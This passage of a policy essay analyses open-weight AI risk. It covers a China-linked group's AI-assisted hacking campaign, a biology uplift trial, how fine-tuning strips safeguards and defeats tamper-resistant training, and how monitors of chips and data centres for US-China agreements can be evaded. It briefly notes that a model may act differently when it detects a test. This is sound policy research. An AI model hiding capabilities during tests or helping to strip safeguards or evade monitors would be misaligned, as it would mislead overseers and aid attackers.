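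CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had been active inside nine organisations. CrowdStrike also told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets had been compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). That count includes targets where the company had only moderate confidence, so nine is the safer figure.

A person still chose the targets and stepped in at important decisions. The model mainly added speed. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that a human hacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. He described the danger as faster and wider use of existing methods rather than a new kind of attack, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. The model seems to have increased the number of attempts more than the skill behind each one, and tests such as ExploitBench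 don't measure that increase.

Publishing the weights may have contributed little to this campaign. CrowdStrike hasn't established whether Vapor Panda ran a downloaded copy or paid for DeepSeek's service, and it couldn't identify a second commercial model the group used. If the group used DeepSeek's service, a closed DeepSeek model would have helped it just as much. ARTEX's documentation suggests that the framework also works with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

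Attackers have used closed models in a similar way. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic noticed the activity and closed the accounts. Nobody could have cut off a group running DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, so open weights would help attackers most in a long campaign that a closed provider would eventually detect.

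Price may matter too. The model's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens in a single Vapor Panda intrusion. At the rates AISI estimated for its own test runs, that many tokens would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $1,190 with Claude Opus 4.6. A government could afford either. But if all 200 targets had needed as many tokens, the totals would be about $3,300 and $238,000, and a small criminal gang could afford only the first. Google's researchers have already seen extortion gangs use ARTEX. DeepSeek's low price is only partly due to its open weights, which help to keep prices down by letting hosts compete.

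Some victims were also easy to attack. In one case, the operator gave the model a 2022 file of authentication keys from a Greek government body's mail server. The organisation had probably not changed the keys since, and the model used them to forge an administrator's credentials and read people's email. Delaying an open-weight model's release by four months wouldn't have helped an organisation that hadn't changed its keys in four years. CrowdStrike's mostly ordinary advice, summarised in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, is to replace keys after any suspected leak, patch internet-facing machines and monitor every server.

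ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but iTnews reports that copies are still circulating, along with a commercial edition.

### The biology trial

No one is publicly known to have used an open-weight model to make a biological weapon. That is only mildly reassuring, because a single attack could kill a great many people. Evidence about how much danger an open release adds has to come from experiments with harmless substitutes.

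*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the most direct experiment, which ran in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use only the internet, and the other could use both the internet and language models. Both groups attempted a series of practical tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus in a laboratory.

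In the group with AI, 5.2 percent of participants completed the core series of tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. The difference is about one person and could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

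The trial doesn't rule out that AI helps novices, because so few people finished in either group that it could have detected only a very large effect. By a standard calculation, a trial of this size would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if AI had raised the completion rate from about 7 percent to more than 20 percent. The trial does make it unlikely that mid-2025 models could turn most beginners into competent virologists. Models that do very well on written biology tests evidently don't give people the manual skill or judgement to do the work.

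This trial compared AI with web search, so it measured what AI added rather than what open weights added. It also didn't include trained biologists, who might benefit more because they can recognise bad advice and already know how to handle the equipment. The models it tested are now out of date. On Epoch AI's general index, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 from April 2026 scores slightly above GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so anyone can now download a model roughly as capable overall as the best models of the trial period. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

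### Safeguards after release

How much danger a highly capable open-weight model adds depends on whether its safeguards survive publication. Trained refusals don't, because they leave most of the model's underlying knowledge in place and attackers can cheaply train them away. Attackers may not even need to remove them. AISI found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of recent open models, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in its comparison.

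Developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on roughly 550 billion tokens, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed material relevant to biological weapons. They used a list of terms to find documents that might be dangerous, then a small classifier to select which of those to drop. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation used in training.

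The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous subject but did about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training. The filtered models had to learn the subject from the beginning, while a model trained to refuse still has the knowledge.

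A filtered model can still understand and use the missing information if somebody puts it into the prompt or gives the model a search tool. Filtering would therefore do more to stop a novice who doesn't know what to look for than an expert who already has the relevant papers. The test also used only 300 million tokens, less than a thousandth of what the models originally learned from, and a government laboratory could assemble more. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as these models, and a model of that size might work out some of what its developer removed.

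Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out of training data than dangerous biology. A model without detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses can still be useful to almost everyone, but many of the skills needed to find a security flaw are also needed to fix one. Filtering the initial training data also wouldn't have been enough to prevent GLM-5.3's jump in hacking ability, which came from later training.

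Chinese developers have begun to weaken their models' offensive cyber skills. Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg in November that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba kept the weights of its newest Qwen model private. The changes followed China's draft export controls. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, calls removing material on these skills from training a good balance of cost and effectiveness, "but it's not perfect". Ding and Anderson cite no tests of whether someone could train the missing skills back in.

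In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model to remove its safeguards, then adjusts the weights to make those attacks fail. Tamirisa and colleagues reported in 2024 that one such method withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Later that year, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei, Carlini and colleagues) showed that fairly small changes to the attack could defeat it, so a model trained this way may resist only the attacks its developer thought of.

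The methods have improved since, but AISI wrote in July 2026 that "no current approach guarantees safety", and recommended using several together. They can make misuse harder, which matters if the likely attacker is an amateur. A developer that relies on them when publishing a model with a dangerous ability is betting that nobody will find a better attack for as long as copies exist.

### Evidence that would favour openness or limits

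Some findings would make open release easier to defend. If investigators learned that most attackers use hosted models, governments could require the hosts to watch for abuse, and withholding weights would add less protection. The argument for limits based on biological risk would be weaker if a larger trial found that novices did no better with 2026 open models than with older ones, or if someone proved that outside experts, given plenty of time and money, couldn't restore filtered knowledge to a model as large as K3. In cybersecurity, open release would be easier to defend if most organisations received and installed fixes well within the open-weight lag.

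Limits on open releases would be more justified if attackers banned from closed services were continuing their attacks with downloaded weights, or if a new open model could reliably break into well-defended networks that earlier ones couldn't. In a biology trial, even a modest improvement among people with some training would matter more than a large one among complete beginners, because far fewer beginners could finish the work.

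The evidence available in late 2026 justifies treating hacking and biological weapons differently. An open model with somewhat better hacking skills than its predecessors adds real but limited harm, and defenders can repair much of the damage. Delaying its release until defenders can fix the flaws it finds is more reasonable than banning it permanently, though two weeks is probably too short. A model that could match Mythos Preview would need much stronger evidence in favour of release. For biological weapons, the one trial is too small and too old to show that current models are safe to publish, and a mistake could be far worse. Before publishing a model's weights, developers should have to show how much the model adds to the danger when its refusals are removed.

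Some of the missing information already exists. If Vapor Panda used DeepSeek's service, for example, the company's records may show an account that used more than a billion input tokens during a single break-in. If no such account exists, the group more likely ran the weights itself or rented them from another host.

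## Whether states could verify and keep an agreement

Even if the United States and China agreed that some models were too dangerous to publish, each would want evidence that the other was not publishing them. How easily it could get that evidence would depend on what they had promised. They might promise not to publish the weights of models above a release threshold, to test every model before publishing it, or not to train models beyond a certain limit.

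### Promises not to publish

Nobody can hide an open-weight release. If Moonshot posted weights that an agreement prohibited, American testers could download them and start the agreed tests the same day. Attackers could download them just as quickly, so a government's promise to prevent such releases protects people only if the certainty of discovery deters it from breaking that promise.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, states that deterrence requires the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty to exceed the expected gain from cheating. The chance of detecting open publication is close to 100 percent, so the penalty need only be slightly larger than the gain. If inspectors had a 10 percent chance of catching secret training, the penalty would have to be more than ten times the gain.

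A government could try to escape the penalty by having someone post the weights anonymously and then blaming hackers. Other countries might be able to tell whose model it was by comparing its answers with those of the developer's own service, but that wouldn't show who leaked the weights. Cankaya describes a similar problem with monitoring equipment, where inspectors can't tell from a failed check whether the cause was cheating or a fault. The agreement collapses if they treat every fault as a violation, but excusing every fault lets cheats pass off violations as faults. States could avoid some of these arguments by holding a developer's home country responsible for any leak unless the developer had met agreed security standards.

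States would have more trouble detecting private transfers than public releases. If a government gave the weights to an ally or an armed group, there would be no public file to test, and other countries would have to rely on their intelligence agencies to find out.

### Promises to test first

Once a developer has published a model, other countries can repeat its tests and expose a false score. They also need to know that the developer ran the tests before publication and on the same weights. A cryptographic hash would help them confirm that the weights are the same. It is a short string calculated from the whole file, and changing even one weight changes it. The developer could give foreign testers the hash before the test without revealing the weights, and anyone could later check it against the published file.

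The hash doesn't show that the model passed. To check that, foreign testers need a way to examine private weights, and the developer needs assurance that they won't copy them. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AISI and Anthropic in which participants could inspect one another's code and then run it on private data without seeing the data. The method relies on confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips that hides a calculation from outsiders. Testers can also keep their questions secret, including those about biological weapons.

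Harack thinks the method is probably good enough for commercial models, but wouldn't rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break in. For more sensitive work, he suggests a neutral data centre that both sides would oversee, though this is still only a proposal. Testers would also need to be able to fine-tune the model inside the secure computer.

The United States and China would also have to agree on the tests. Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that China cannot separate an evaluation system based on American companies' closed models from those companies' interests. A Chinese pledge that outsiders can't check does little to reassure Washington. Dong proposes that scientists from both countries and elsewhere design the tests together, and that they keep testing because a model may behave differently when it detects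 a test.

### Promises not to train

A training limit is much harder to check. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), inspectors must confirm both that known data centres are doing what their owners declare and that there are no hidden ones.

One way to check known data centres is to measure the electricity their chips use. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip was idle or answering requests. A program then looked for departures from that pattern. It detected all 188 scored episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

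That result is impressive, but the test model had only 168 million weights, and Kimi K3 has about 17,000 times as many. If every chip in a data centre with 100,000 chips produced false alarms at the same rate, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour, so they would need a way to combine the readings. Kimpson also found that if the operator secretly trained a model while inspectors were recording the normal pattern, the monitor could later miss hidden training without any sign of failure. In two earlier experiments that Kimpson cites, programs recognised ordinary training with 97 and 98 percent accuracy, but one caught only 43 percent of training that was disguised in a particular way.

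| Method | What it checks | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Download and test the published weights | Whether a public model exceeds the threshold | Government testers do this already |
| Test private weights on a secure computer | Whether a model passes before publication | Demonstrated, but not against a hostile great power |
| Measure a chip's electric current | Whether a chip is secretly training | Demonstrated on one chip |
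| Record network traffic and rerun some of the work | Whether a data centre did what its owner declared | Pilots under way on racks of chips |
| Record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world | What went in and out | Designed |
| Search satellite images | Whether a large data centre is hidden | Works on large sites that nobody has disguised |

The pilots in the table come from *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, the engineering firm that hosted Kimpson's chip. Amodo is building one of them on a rack of H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, is letting a government-funded team attack its monitoring equipment and publish any failures. The traffic recorder exists as a schematic in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026).

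Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around devices like these until research has advanced considerably. Staff interviews and whistleblower rewards could start sooner, but they depend on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections can often replace missing technology. If so, the missing technology would matter less than whether Washington and Beijing would let each other's inspectors into their most valuable data centres.

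Inspectors can't visit a site they don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that one program for searching satellite images found every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, and missed all the smaller ones. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers, which look odd on a small building, while one with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hotel. They don't think outsiders could rule out that a government was hiding a data centre with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. They estimate that about a million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips might remain unaccounted for after investigators had traced most of them to their owners.

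A country with 10,000 hidden H100s could exceed the cap in MIRI's draft treaty in little more than a day. A higher cap would give spies and whistleblowers more time to expose the chips, but it would also permit more capable models.

A state might also break an agreement openly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests judging an agreement by how much the first country to break it would improve its chance of winning the AI race. If inspectors only watch the chips, a government can expel them and resume training the same day.

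### A two-country example

Suppose the United States and China are each deciding whether to let their developers publish a model that would help criminals and terrorists everywhere. If either publishes, both suffer harm worth 4. A country that publishes alone gains users and influence worth 3, while the other loses ground worth 2. If both publish, the gains and losses in influence cancel out. The numbers are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter.

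| | China restrains | China publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | US 0, China 0 | US −6, China −1 |
| **United States publishes** | US −1, China −6 | US −4, China −4 |

If China holds back, the United States does better by holding back too, since its payoff is 0 instead of −1. If China publishes, the harm is already done and the United States would only lose influence by holding back, so it does better by publishing. The same is true for China. Mutual restraint and mutual publication are therefore both stable, but both countries prefer mutual restraint.

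Each country's choice depends on how much it trusts the other. If q is the chance that the other shows restraint, restraint gives an average of −6(1 − q) and publishing gives −q − 4(1 − q). Restraint is better when q is more than two-thirds. If the harm were 8 instead of 4, q would only have to be more than about 29 percent. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes a similar argument about racing to build superintelligence, which it calls a trust dilemma. It concludes that a race would be so dangerous that even highly imperfect verification could be enough for cooperation.

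Restraint breaks down if the country that is behind gains much more from openness. Suppose publishing alone brings China a gain of 6, because free weights are its best way to win customers from American companies with stronger models. China then nets 2 by publishing alone and 0 by holding back, so it publishes regardless of what the United States does. The United States publishes in response, and both end up at −4.

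The United States might not even publish its own models in response. If publishing also cost American companies 3 in lost sales, the country would get −7 by matching China and −6 by keeping its models closed. It would therefore keep them closed and China would keep its payoff of 2, so the threat to publish in return would not deter China.

### American and Chinese interests

That last version resembles today's market. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Economic Warfare & Chinese AI* points out that investors value the leading American developers at trillions of dollars because they expect customers to pay for abilities that Chinese companies are giving away. A promise not to publish the strongest models would change little for OpenAI and Anthropic, which already keep theirs closed. But it would deprive Moonshot and DeepSeek of one of their main ways to compete, so China would presumably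 want something in return.

American officials also want to compete by releasing open models. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States needed more of them to counter China, according to América TeVé's *Estrategia global de seguridad de IA depende de cooperación EEUU-China*. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that restricting American releases would send developers around the world to Chinese models. If this view prevails in Washington, the United States will have more to gain from publishing than the example assumes.

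China may gain less from openness as its developers catch up and have more to lose by giving away their best models. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, warn that the government's support for open weights may not last. But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have predicted a forced retreat from openness since January 2025, and the releases have continued.

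It is also unclear how much harm Beijing expects from open models. Chen Yixin, head of China's Ministry of State Security, warned in September that AI threatened the country through cyberattacks and political subversion, América TeVé reported. But he singled out models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so his warning is little evidence of how dangerous he thinks Chinese open-weight models are.

### A third publisher

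Suppose the United States and China both show restraint, but France lets Mistral publish. All three countries suffer the harm, but Mistral has the market for the strongest open models to itself, so France might gain even more than China would have. If France's gain were also 6, it would get 2 by publishing and 0 by showing restraint.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) offers a way to estimate how much sooner attackers would get an equivalent of a withheld model if France stayed out of an agreement. It assumes that they can get one by several independent routes, such as theft, distillation or a foreign release, and that the rates of these routes add up. If theft and distillation alone would take two years on average, their combined rate is 0.5 a year. If a French release would take one year on average, its rate is 1 a year. The total rate is then 1.5 a year, so the average wait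 would be eight months, which is 16 months shorter than without the French release.

France is easier to bring in than this suggests. Mistral still trails the leading developers, so the United States and China would have some time to negotiate before it could undermine the agreement. The European Commission could also order Mistral to withdraw a dangerous model from the EU market, though this would be too late once the model's weights were published. The United States and China could offer France chips or access to their closed models in return for restraint. But if they did, South Korea or the United Arab Emirates might ask for the same, and other countries would have a reason to develop a dangerous model in order to be rewarded for withholding it.

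### What could change the payoffs

The next table returns to the case where China gains 6 by publishing alone. The last column shows how confident China would have to be that the United States would restrain itself.

| Change | China's result if both restrain | China's result if it publishes alone | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | China publishes regardless |
| A serious incident raises the harm from 4 to 8 | 0 | −2 | 50% |
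| China receives benefits worth 3 while both restrain | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| China pays a trade penalty worth 3 for publishing alone | 0 | −1 | 67% |

A serious AI incident could prompt states to cooperate. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which even rivals cooperated fairly quickly. In The Wire China, Loke and Casper argue that cooperation on open-weight AI shouldn't have to wait for a "Chernobyl Moment". An incident could also worsen relations if each country blamed the other. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says it isn't clear how Beijing or Washington could assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents wasn't a deliberate attack.

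The benefit China has asked for is chips. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024, the Americans wanted to discuss the risks of AI and the Chinese wanted an end to restrictions on chip sales, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Selling China more chips would help it train the models the agreement was meant to keep unpublished. Baker and colleagues see a possible compromise, in which the United States sells chips whose use it can verify instead of banning sales to whole countries. With today's technology, China would have to let American inspectors into its data centres.

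As a penalty, MacCarthy proposes barring the sale in the United States of any AI model that doesn't comply with American safety rules. He thinks exempting open models removes an incentive for China to cooperate. The ban would hurt companies that sell access to their models in America more than those that only give the weights away. It would also hurt American start-ups that rely on cheap Chinese models, and China might retaliate, so Beijing might doubt that Washington would enforce it.

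Repeated dealings can help because a country that breaks its promise once may lose the other's cooperation later. Suppose that after any breach both countries publish every later generation of models. If China broke the agreement, it would gain 2 once and then lose 4 in each later generation. It would do better to keep the agreement if it valued each generation more than a third as much as the one before. This threat works only if the United States would respond to a breach, and if neither government thinks the next model will give it a permanent advantage.

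Trump and Xi have met three times this year and have a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027, so both have dealings beyond AI to protect. But Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If an agreement depends on the two leaders personally, it may not last for many generations of AI models.

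### Rivalry and the fear of non-state attackers

The case against any agreement starts from the idea that great powers care more about their relative strength than about safety. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models each country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, multiplied by a measure of the rivalry's intensity. In this model, a country that slows down while its rival continues always becomes less secure, so both keep racing even though they would be safer if both slowed down.

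The American and Chinese governments often behave this way. Prensa Libre's *Xi Jinping y Donald Trump buscan una IA segura* reported in September that neither had shown any wish to slow AI development. It quotes Selina Xu, a researcher in Eric Schmidt's office, who has heard Chinese officials say that American chip controls are already slowing them down. The Straits Times reported that Kyle Chan of Brookings called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". This argument is hard to answer for limits on training, because restraint would reduce a country's own capability while its rival might be cheating in a data centre that nobody could find.

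This argument is much less convincing for a promise not to publish model weights. A country that withholds a model's weights can still use the model in its own army, companies and laboratories, so its capability doesn't fall. Publishing might even help the rival, whose engineers can download the weights. By the logic of *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, neither country has a military reason to publish, so the remaining reasons are commercial gain and influence.

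Both countries also have reason to fear attackers that no government controls. After the Beijing summit in May, Bessent said the two countries would draw up a protocol to keep non-state actors from getting powerful models, according to Kommersant. MacCarthy notes that American and Chinese police already work together against online scam centres and child pornography networks. In July, the United States, China and 19 other Asia-Pacific economies endorsed open-source AI with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC*, though that phrase is vague. Withholding weights should also work best against attackers with few resources, who Commey assumes have hardly any other way to get an equivalent model.

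A narrow agreement could let developers publish everything except models that would seriously help someone make a biological weapon. Moonshot would give up very little by removing that knowledge from its models, since few paying customers need it. If China gained only 1 instead of 6 by publishing the unfiltered version alone, it would get −3 by publishing and 0 by restraining. It would then need to be only 40 percent sure that the United States would restrain too. Hacking would be much harder to include, because attackers rely on many of the same programming skills that Moonshot's customers pay for.
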